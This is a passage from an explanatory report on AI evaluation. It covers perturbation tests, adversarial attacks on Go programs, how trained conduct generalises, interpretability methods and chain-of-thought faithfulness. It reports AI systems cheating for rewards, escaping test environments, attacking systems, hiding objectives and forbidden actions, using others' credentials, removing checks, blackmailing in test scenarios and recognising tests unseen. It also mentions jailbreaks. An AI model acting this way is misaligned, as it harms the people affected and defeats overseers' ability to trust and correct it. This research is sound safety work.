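Suppose 500 pairs give b = 50 and c = 50. Accuracy is the same, but a fifth of the results have changed. A report with only the two averages would miss this. Testers should also run the original questions twice, since a model's answers vary even when the input is identical. If 18% of results change between identical runs, the perturbation explains very little of the 20%.

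If the perturbation has no effect, a changed answer is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. When 60 answers become wrong and 25 become right, accuracy drops by 7 points, and chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in 1,000 tests. The drop may still be a side effect of the edit, because replacing a word can make a sentence longer or stranger. Testers therefore need a control that disturbs the text in a similar way without removing the feature they are studying.

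### Causal questions without familiar words

Language models may answer questions about causes by reasoning from the facts they receive, or by recalling that words such as "smoking" and "cancer" go together. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) used a perturbation test to separate these explanations. They took yes-or-no questions from CLadder, a benchmark in which models must work out what follows from given probabilities, and replaced the variable names with placeholders. "Smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂, while the numbers stayed the same. A model that reasons from the numbers should do equally well on both versions.

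Some CLadder questions are about interventions, such as whether taking up smoking would raise the chance of cancer. The table shows average accuracy on these questions and on two multiple-choice benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE, before and after the change. The smaller models' averages on CRASS and e-CARE leave out one model that gave the same answer to every question.

| Benchmark | Models with 3.8–14 billion parameters | Models with 70 billion or more |
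|---|---|---|
| CLadder (interventions) | 61.8% → 54.2% | 64.2% → 57.5% |
| CRASS (what would have happened) | 74.8% → 47.8% | 91.6% → 62.0% |
| e-CARE (everyday causes) | 68.3% → 57.2% | 81.1% → 63.0% |

Scale did not close the gap, but it helped somewhat when accuracy is compared with guessing. On the CLadder questions, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters (mostly weights, whose number is a measure of a model's size) lost 8.6 points, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, lost 10.2. Eight of the nine large models lost accuracy. Guessing gives about 50% on yes-or-no questions, and the smaller models lost about two thirds of their advantage over guessing, while the larger ones lost about half.

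The smaller models' changes in accuracy support the idea that they relied on familiar words. Their accuracy fell by 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 points on questions about smoking, topics on which internet text contains strong claims about causes. It rose by 8.8 points on questions about water.

Yu and Zhou also ran a control with CLadder questions that already used invented words. Replacing these words with placeholders had almost no effect on average accuracy, which suggests that the placeholders were harmless. However, this is limited evidence, because two of the five models gave the same answer to all or nearly all of the invented-word questions and the other three scored close to chance, so they had little accuracy to lose.

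The changed questions also have faults. In one printed example, the original asks whether taking the assigned drugs increases the chance of freckles. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered "no" with 99.5% confidence, then "yes" with 52.7% confidence after the change. But "freckles" is X₃ in the changed version's list of probabilities and X₂ in its final question, so the two versions don't ask the same thing. Yu and Zhou chose the examples with the largest falls in confidence, so such faults may be less common in the full set. They acknowledge that the method sometimes produces slightly ungrammatical text, but argue that this can't explain most of the effect.

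The larger drops on CRASS and e-CARE are harder to interpret because the researchers replaced every noun. To work out what would have happened if someone had touched the X₁, a person or model has to know whether X₁ is a fire or a cushion. The drops therefore reflect both reliance on familiar words and the loss of information needed to answer.

Most of the models also had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which does write it out, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, although about 20% of its outputs were unusable. With five worked examples, Qwen2.5-14B scored 72.2% on the changed questions, above the 64.0% it scored on the originals without examples. The study is good evidence that open models of very different sizes rely on familiar words when they answer immediately. It did not test proprietary models, and it does not show that language models cannot reason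 about causes.

### Superhuman Go programs that lost to strange play

The board game Go provides a clearer case, because each game has a definite winner. KataGo is a free program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to defeat it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat the adversary.

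In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The adversary's most effective strategy led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, which the adversary then slowly surrounded. KataGo kept playing elsewhere, as if the ring were safe, until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs that the adversary had never played.

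A program's average skill and its robustness are different quantities. If P(o) is how often the program meets opponent o, and W(o) is its chance of beating that opponent, then

average skill = Σ P(o) × W(o)

worst-case skill = the lowest W(o)

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so it rarely faced play like the adversary's. If the ring strategy appeared in one training game in a million and KataGo lost every one of those games, its average win rate would fall by only 0.0001 percentage points. Training would therefore do little to fix the weakness, but an adversary can create the same position in every game.

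Later attempts to defend KataGo had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had trained it on hand-made positions containing rings, but a new adversary beat that version 91% of the time. After a second defence, many rounds of training against successive adversaries, a fresh adversary still won 81% of games. The third defence, a program built on a different kind of neural network, lost 78%. Some defences stopped known attacks, but most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, so the programs had learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general.

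Finding these attacks took far more computation and many more games against the target than an ordinary opponent could manage. Like any red-teaming result, the 97% figure does not measure how often the system fails in ordinary play, let alone how often language models fail. But it does show that a system with very high average skill may not be robust, even in a game with fixed rules where developers had every opportunity to practise.

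### How trained conduct spreads to new situations

Training can also change how a model behaves in situations the training didn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it advised a bored user to try random expired medicines and suggested ways to make money that involved theft and violence.

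In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the same kind of code did not produce the wider change. This makes it unlikely that the code alone was responsible, and the apparent deceit in the original examples seems to have mattered more. In follow-up work that Astral Codex Ten describes, training a model to give the 19th-century names of birds led it to express 19th-century opinions about women.

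Bad conduct can also spread in a more limited way. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a large Claude model trained on 80 sets of tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It never made such attacks before this training. But the trained model appeared aligned in tests without an obvious grader or a reward for misconduct, so most ordinary alignment tests would have missed the problem. An evaluator could look for this pattern with a perturbation test that keeps the request the same and adds or removes a visible grader.

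Training a model to behave well in some situations can also improve its behaviour in others. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* reports that OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and concern for people's wellbeing in realistic conversations. The model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception and cheating, which suggests the model had learned more than how to answer medical questions.

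The type of training makes a large difference. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied three tests in which a fictional situation tempts a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, in different ways and measured how often it did so.

| Training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
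| No additional training | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, with good conduct | 15% |
| A similar amount, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens with ethical reasoning | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users about their own dilemmas | about 1% |

In the advice data, a person faced the dilemma and the model advised them, whereas in the tests the model itself had to act. Although the advice data was much less like the tests, training on it achieved the same result with one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment that none of the data imitated. Training directly on test-like cases improved scores on similar tests but did not reduce misconduct on this assessment.

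The researchers had asked Claude to rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When they skipped this step, the rate of misaligned actions rose from about 1% to 19%, so the subject of the advice was not enough by itself to keep the rate low. Kutasov and colleagues think that good explanations teach a model principles it can apply elsewhere, though they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

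The original misconduct also has a plausible explanation. Nearly all of the relevant safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of conversations without tools, while the tests involved an agent with tools. In this unfamiliar environment, the model may have fallen back on patterns from pre-training, including fiction about dangerous AI. When only the AI's name was changed in one scenario, the model misbehaved more often under other names than as Claude, which supports this idea. In another experiment, adding descriptions of tools to training for harmless conduct made the model improve faster on the tests, even though the tools were never useful.

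Li's team got much better results in similar tests by teaching models the reasons for their values before fine-tuning. The Decoder reports that the average rate of misaligned actions fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers studied only one form of misalignment and did not check whether the improvement would survive later reinforcement learning. In their own study, Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement survived reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness in a smaller Claude model.

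Lindsey, from the same company, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measured rate. It came seven months after Kutasov's study and after incidents in which newer AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

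Kutasov and colleagues show that carefully designed training can extend good conduct to situations the researchers chose to test. Lindsey's judgement is about what often happens across a developer's attempts, and it is the safer starting point for an assessor who has no results from unfamiliar situations. A low rate of misconduct should count for much less if the developer trained on cases that resemble the test. An assessment should therefore state how closely the training data resemble the test and give results from at least one test that was not used in training.

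### How far better models solve the problem

There is good evidence that models which do better on familiar data also do better on new data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new version of ImageNet, a famous image test, using the original method. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new version, but the models ranked in almost the same order, and improvements on the old test came with slightly larger improvements on the new one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a close relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data across many models and several types of shift in the data.

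The Caliper results partly show the same pattern. Across the nine large models, accuracy on the original CLadder questions correlates with accuracy on the changed ones at about 0.77. Choosing the model that scores best on the original questions would therefore usually be a sensible way to get a good score on the changed ones.

Larger models also receive fewer inputs that are unlike their training data, because their developers train them on so much text. A dialect or file format unfamiliar to a small model may appear thousands of times in a large model's training data. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that was trained on images and captions from the web and handled new kinds of picture unusually well. They traced most of this advantage to the diversity of its training data.

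If robustness comes mainly from broad training data, a model may still fail on whatever that data did not cover, and outsiders can rarely check what that was because developers seldom publish the data. Miller and colleagues also found an exception to the relationship between old and new accuracy: it broke down for images of tissue from different hospitals, a setting much like the pneumonia example. To forecast a score from the relationship, testers need results from other models on the same kind of new data, which they won't have for a change that nobody foresaw.

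Even a strong correlation leaves large differences between individual models. On CRASS, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both scored 94.2% on the original questions. When Yu and Zhou replaced the nouns, the Llama model scored 71.9% and the Qwen model 60.6%. Some of the changed questions may have been unanswerable, but both models faced the same ones, and their original scores did not predict the 11-point difference.

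Correlations between averages are also a poor guide to the worst case, as KataGo's defeats show. Evidence about accuracy may not apply to conduct either, because training a model on cases like those in a test can improve its score on that test with little effect elsewhere.

Testers can search for unfamiliar situations instead of waiting for them. OpenAI gives auditor agents large amounts of computation to alter tasks and environments, watch how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. Turning such findings into fixed tests makes surprises less likely in known situations, but no theory yet predicts whether behaviour learned in training will spread as widely as it did after training on insecure code, or appear only in tasks with a visible grader.

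## Examining a model's internal computation

Researchers could better predict how far trained behaviour will spread if they knew what training had changed inside the network. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Their tools can identify some causes of particular answers, but none can yet rule out a dangerous mechanism.

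### Why access to every number is not enough

A developer can record every weight and activation in its model and repeat the calculation exactly. The record contains each step from the prompt to the answer, but the numbers aren't labelled. If the prompt describes a patient, the record doesn't show which numbers represent the patient's age, or what the answer would have been for an older patient. The record can also be too long for a person to read. At one number per second, reading a trillion weights would take more than 30,000 years.

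A useful explanation of a model's computation is much shorter than the computation itself and still predicts what happens when something changes. Researchers first hoped to find such explanations in single neurons, the simple units that make up a network. If one neuron responded only to cats, its activity would show when the network was processing something about cats. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the activity of each of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

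### Three concepts in two numbers

One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts, called features, than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap.

Suppose a tiny network has to store three features, A, B and C, in only two numbers. It can give each feature an arrow, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

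The network stores features by adding their arrows, which gives a pair of numbers. To read a feature, it multiplies each number in the pair by the matching number in that feature's arrow, then adds the two results.

| Features present | Stored pair | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

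When only A is present, the readings of B and C are negative when they should be zero. The network can fix this with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. But when A and B are both present, each halves the other's reading. When all three are present, their arrows cancel, and the network stores the same pair of numbers as when none are present.

These errors matter little if the features rarely appear together. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any feature have more than one. The network can therefore store a third feature with only occasional mistakes.

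Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks that learned such arrangements by themselves when features were rare, including a pentagon of five features in two dimensions. In a replication for *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a network with five dimensions represented 16 or 17 features, and one with 20 dimensions represented 41 to 46 with roughly a fifth of the interference. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the toy model as

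x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here f lists the strengths of the features, x is what the network stores, and f′ is its estimate of f. The columns of W are the arrows, and b is a learned adjustment. The matrix WᵀW shows how much each feature contributes to each reading. In the three-feature example, each feature contributes 1 to its own reading and −0.5 to each of the others.

Researchers disagree about how often neurons in large models have several unrelated jobs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that flawed network designs and weak tools made neurons look more tangled than they are. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Some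 odd combinations make sense once researchers watch them develop. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% compares two different measures. The older figure measures how well a short description predicted a neuron's activity, while the newer one is the share of neurons with one main function. Cammarata notes that the newer figure depends on how auditors treat weak activity and what they count as one thing, and calls the whole argument a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some support for it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reporting that neurons in open models rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Even if the hypothesis and this finding are both correct, a list of what each neuron detects doesn't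 explain how millions of them combine to produce a decision.

### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for one concept that a researcher has chosen in advance. It takes in activations from examples that people have labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests, and learns a weight for each activation:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A high score means the new input resembles the examples that contain the concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example with three neurons whose average activations on text about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. If a researcher uses those averages as the weights, a new text with activations of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3 scores about 0.67, while one with 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores 0.08, so the first text is probably about cats. The model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe on every message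 takes very little extra compute.

With 4,000 activations and 1,000 training examples, a probe can nearly always fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so a high score on those examples proves almost nothing. Testers need to score the probe on examples it was not trained on, preferably from a different source. They can also train a second probe on shuffled labels, which should do no better than chance on new examples. Finally, they can compare the probe with a keyword search. If the search does just as well, there was no need to look inside the model.

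Examples from different sources help expose shortcuts that a probe may have learned. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected harmful and harmless prompts in 2025, the two sets differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A probe could have scored well on prompts from the same two sets just by detecting brackets.

Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present in a model's activations, not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might identify a patient's country from a medical model's activations even though the country has no effect on the diagnosis. To test whether it has an effect, researchers have to change the activations that represent the country and see whether the diagnosis changes.

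### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to find features without being told what to look for. It takes in a large collection of a model's activations and yields a dictionary of features, along with the strength of each one on every input. It is a small network trained to rebuild the activations from a few features at a time. For a list of activations x, it calculates

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

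x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here f contains the feature strengths, usually many more numbers than x, and x̂ is the reconstruction. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the autoencoder's own weights. Training adjusts them to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. An SAE learns to approximate a search for the smallest set of features that can rebuild the stored numbers. In the three-feature example, reading each arrow separately gave 0.5 for both A and B. But the stored pair (0.5, 0.87) is the sum of their arrows, so this search, given the arrows, would recover both features at full strength.

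The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. If a feature has true strength s, the value of f that minimises (s − f)² + λf is s − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the SAE would record a feature of strength 1 as 0.9 and miss any feature weaker than 0.1. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, proposes a design that reduces such side effects.

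People or language models then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. These labels can oversimplify. Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Testers can check a label by using it to predict the feature's activity on new texts, including those that activate it only weakly. However, they cannot compare the label with a known correct answer, because nobody knows which features a language model contains, or whether it has a definite set of them.

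Another check is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model performs. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth of the computation. SAEs have changed since then, but the test remains useful because anything missing from the reconstruction is also missing from the auditor's dictionary.

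### When simple probes did better

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler tools could not. They chose to test this by detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They made the task difficult by adding jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and by turning some harmful requests into harmless ones, such as asking only how many words a dangerous request contained.

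The team trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. The team had expected a detector based on a few SAE features to generalise better, because it would have less opportunity to learn irrelevant details, but a single feature could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar data but did clearly worse on the new data, and further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

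Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions did significantly worse on unfamiliar data than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAEs had probably discarded information about harmful intent. SAEs did help the researchers discover the formatting differences between their two sets of prompts. Correcting those differences helped the linear probes too, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

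The result holds beyond one task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE-based probes with logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, across many datasets. On average, the SAE-based probes did worse under every condition tested. Simple methods could also match SAEs at finding faults in datasets. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team recalls that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once it tried hard to find a strong baseline. An assessor should therefore check how well the best simple alternative did before crediting an interpretability tool with a detection.

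These tests gave probes an advantage, because the researchers already had thousands of labelled examples of what they wanted to detect. An auditor looking for an unknown problem has no such examples. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, individual neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword or similarity searches. That makes neurons a reasonable option when there are no labelled examples.

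### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram meant to show how features combine to produce a model's response to a single prompt. Each point is an active feature, and each arrow represents an estimate of how strongly one feature raised or lowered another's activation.

*Circuit Tracing* describes the method. Researchers first train a replacement for part of the model, which uses sparse features to imitate the combined effect of the neurons. When they run a prompt, they add "error nodes" for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and hold them fixed. Finally, they calculate how the features influence one another, remove weak connections and group similar features by hand.

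Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, using 30 million features. In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a remembered shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning. In another test, features for the word "rabbit" were active before the model began writing a line of verse ending in that word.

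The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, a graph captured only a small part of what the model was doing, and the published examples are successes. Tracing a good graph took an experienced person one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. The method also cannot explain the attention patterns it holds fixed, so a graph might show that a model copied a user's mistaken hint without showing why it attended to the hint.

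Nobody can interpret a graph's error nodes, so readers can check how much of the graph's influence passes through them. Even when little does, the graph describes the replacement model rather than the original, so it is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on the original.

### Changing activations to test a cause

In a causal intervention, researchers change particular activations while the model runs and measure the effect on its output. If the model used the Texas features to reach "Austin", replacing them should change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the features for Dallas made it name other state capitals, while suppressing those for "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals.

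A large enough disturbance can change almost any answer, so an intervention needs a control. In one experiment, a model given a disguised request for bomb-making instructions spelled out "BOMB" but did not refuse. Strengthening a feature representing bomb-making could make the model refuse immediately, while strengthening features that merely responded to the word "bomb" raised the chance of an immediate refusal to at most 6% at any strength the researchers tried. This suggests that the model had recognised the word but not the request for instructions. Testers can also change randomly chosen features by the same amount and check that the model still writes normally.

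Agreement between an intervention and an attribution graph can be weaker evidence for the graph than it seems, because the technique holds some of the early activations at their changed values, which guarantees that part of the result will match. The researchers therefore treat changes in the model's final output as the most important evidence.

### A model trained to hide its objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model with a hidden objective so that teams of auditors could try to discover it. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on fictional documents describing these biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then taught it to exploit some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

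The model also began to exploit biases that it had only read about, for example by ending a poem with a rhyme about its own task. This suggested that it had learned a general objective of pleasing the reward model instead of a list of separate habits. Asking the model about its aims would have helped little, because it had been trained to hide them.

Lindsey and colleagues later looked for the objective inside the model. They found a feature that responded to descriptions of the biases and tested it on 100 short questions and statements. When they formatted these as conversations between a person and an assistant, the feature was active in all 100. Without that formatting, it was active in only one, a request for a poem, which related to one of the biases. The model therefore seemed to associate the biases with its role as an assistant, whatever the subject.

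They then suppressed this feature and several related ones. The table shows how often the model exhibited three of the behaviours before and after.

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the task to a poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising a user who asked about law schools to call 9-1-1 | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |

The drops are too large to dismiss, although the last two rows come from only 50 samples. The chocolate bias had two sources. Most of it came from features for ordinary recipes, which training had apparently linked directly to chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed one answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables", so they contributed too. An auditor who found only one source would have had a correct but incomplete explanation.

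These experiments are strong evidence that the objective affected the model's behaviour, but the researchers already knew the objective and had trained their features on data that included the documents describing it. Someone examining a new commercial model would not know what to look for.

Shone and Dunlap studied a search that requires less prior knowledge. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and found that the differences helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

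### Translating activations into words

A newer tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), turns activations directly into text. It starts as two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so a good description should contain the information that the activation carried.

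Because the descriptions are easy to read, people may trust them too much. The training doesn't explicitly reward a description for being true or understandable. The first copy might add a plausible detail that doesn't affect the reconstruction, or use an odd phrase that only the second copy can decode. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts.

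AI agents also used the tool to investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. They did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This task is more relevant to a real audit than a detection test with thousands of labelled examples, though someone had still planted the misalignment.

### Internal evidence in developers' assessments

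Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoders revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

By November 2026, Anthropic had assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 using interpretability alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, but acknowledged that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

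Anthropic also uses evidence from a model's internals to investigate incidents. Lindsey explains that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation influenced it. This is an easier use of the tools than assessing a model before release, when evaluators have to anticipate actions nobody has seen yet. After an incident, investigators already know what the harmful action was and can work backwards from it.

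When a developer cites evidence from a model's internal computation, an assessor can ask how many transcripts the researchers examined, who chose them and whether an intervention changed the model's behaviour.

### Why it is hard to show that a mechanism is absent

One good example is enough to show that a mechanism is present. The features for reward-model biases, for instance, were active in the expected conversations, and suppressing them reduced the expected behaviour. To show that no harmful mechanism exists, a researcher would have to account for every part of the network that could produce harm, on every input that could trigger it.

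Current tools can miss a mechanism in many ways. The mechanism may depend on an attention pattern that the graph holds fixed, or on information that ended up in an error node. It may also be inactive on every prompt in the audit, as a password-locked skill is without its password. Even on the right prompt, a lack of evidence for a mechanism can be ambiguous. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they studied. They could not tell whether the model had not planned the others or their dictionary lacked features for the planned words.

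Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular harmful mechanism. The audit would find the mechanism 30% of the time if it existed, and would wrongly report it 1% of the time if it did not. A positive result raises the probability to about 77%, and a successful intervention could raise it further. A negative result lowers the probability only from 10% to about 7%. If the audit could find the mechanism 95% of the time, a negative result would lower the probability to about 0.6%.

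Nobody knows what fraction of naturally occurring mechanisms these methods detect. Attribution graphs were informative on a quarter of prompts, but that figure isn't a detection rate. Lindsey and colleagues judge that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

Blind tests on planted mechanisms can estimate how often auditors miss one. If auditors found all 20 planted mechanisms, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate would be about 14%, by the same calculation as for failure-free trials. As with models trained to sandbag, the result might not apply to mechanisms that arose during ordinary training.

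### Full understanding or useful tools

Interpretability researchers disagree about what their goal should be. Some want a complete account of how a network works, built up from its components. Others want tools that solve a practical problem better than existing methods, even if most of the network remains unexplained.

Google DeepMind's team moved to the second position during 2025 and explained the change that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now tries to work directly on important safety problems and to measure its progress with experiments. Smith and colleagues had earlier given one reason for this approach, arguing that if a technique will eventually make models understandable, it should already let people do something new. They also doubted that networks contain a definite set of "true concepts" to discover, and thought a decent approximation might be enough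 to detect deception. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example, because researchers suppressed a few internal signals and so answered a question that mattered for a safety assessment.

The argument for a fuller account is that practical tests reward researchers for finding what they already know how to look for. Someone has to think of deception before training a probe to detect it. Lindsey and colleagues argue that forming the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step, and will get harder as models become more capable. Their graphs revealed mechanisms that they say they would not have guessed, though they didn't record their guesses beforehand. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are already understandable, a fuller account may also be more achievable than it seemed in 2025.

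In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its priorities over the past year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had previously focused on fully understanding networks by breaking them into components. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

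The change was partly a response to AI models' abilities and behaviour. Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, which makes monitors that read only text less reliable. AI systems had also attacked real targets, and developers needed to explain why. A complete theory in ten years would not help with either problem now.

For someone assessing a current model, the practical researchers have the better argument about which evidence to trust. A probe that beats a keyword search on unfamiliar data has a measurable benefit, while a persuasive diagram that no intervention has tested may describe only the replacement network. But a detector for known problems cannot rule out unknown ones, and broader understanding might eventually help with that. Researchers could compare the two approaches through blind audits. They could give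 several teams the same models and amount of time, equip only some teams with interpretability tools, and count how many planted problems each team finds and how many harmless models it wrongly flags.

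## Using a model's written reasoning as evidence

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before an answer or action. Anyone with a transcript can read it, whereas examining activations takes specialist tools and access to the model's internals. The chain of thought is often the only evidence an assessor has of why a model acted as it did, but it can leave out the factor that determined the answer.

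### Why the text looks like a window

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. The steps it writes can therefore be part of the computation that produces its answer. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, a model can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 1,692. If someone changes 282 to 292 before the model continues, the answer will probably change to 1,702.

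Other computation doesn't appear in the written reasoning at all, because the model runs through all its layers to produce each token and outputs only the token. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the question about Dallas, for example, its features for Texas were active, but it wrote only "Austin".

Training also shapes the reasoning a model writes. If a developer rewards correct final answers, the model becomes more likely to write whatever text tends to come before them, whether or not that text describes how it reached them. If the reward also depends on how the reasoning reads, training can favour text that merely sounds sensible.

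Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated explanation reflects the computation that produced its answer. Since nobody can fully read that computation, researchers usually test faithfulness indirectly.

### The hint test

The standard test plants a known influence and checks whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different, wrong option.
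3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases, the rate is 25%.

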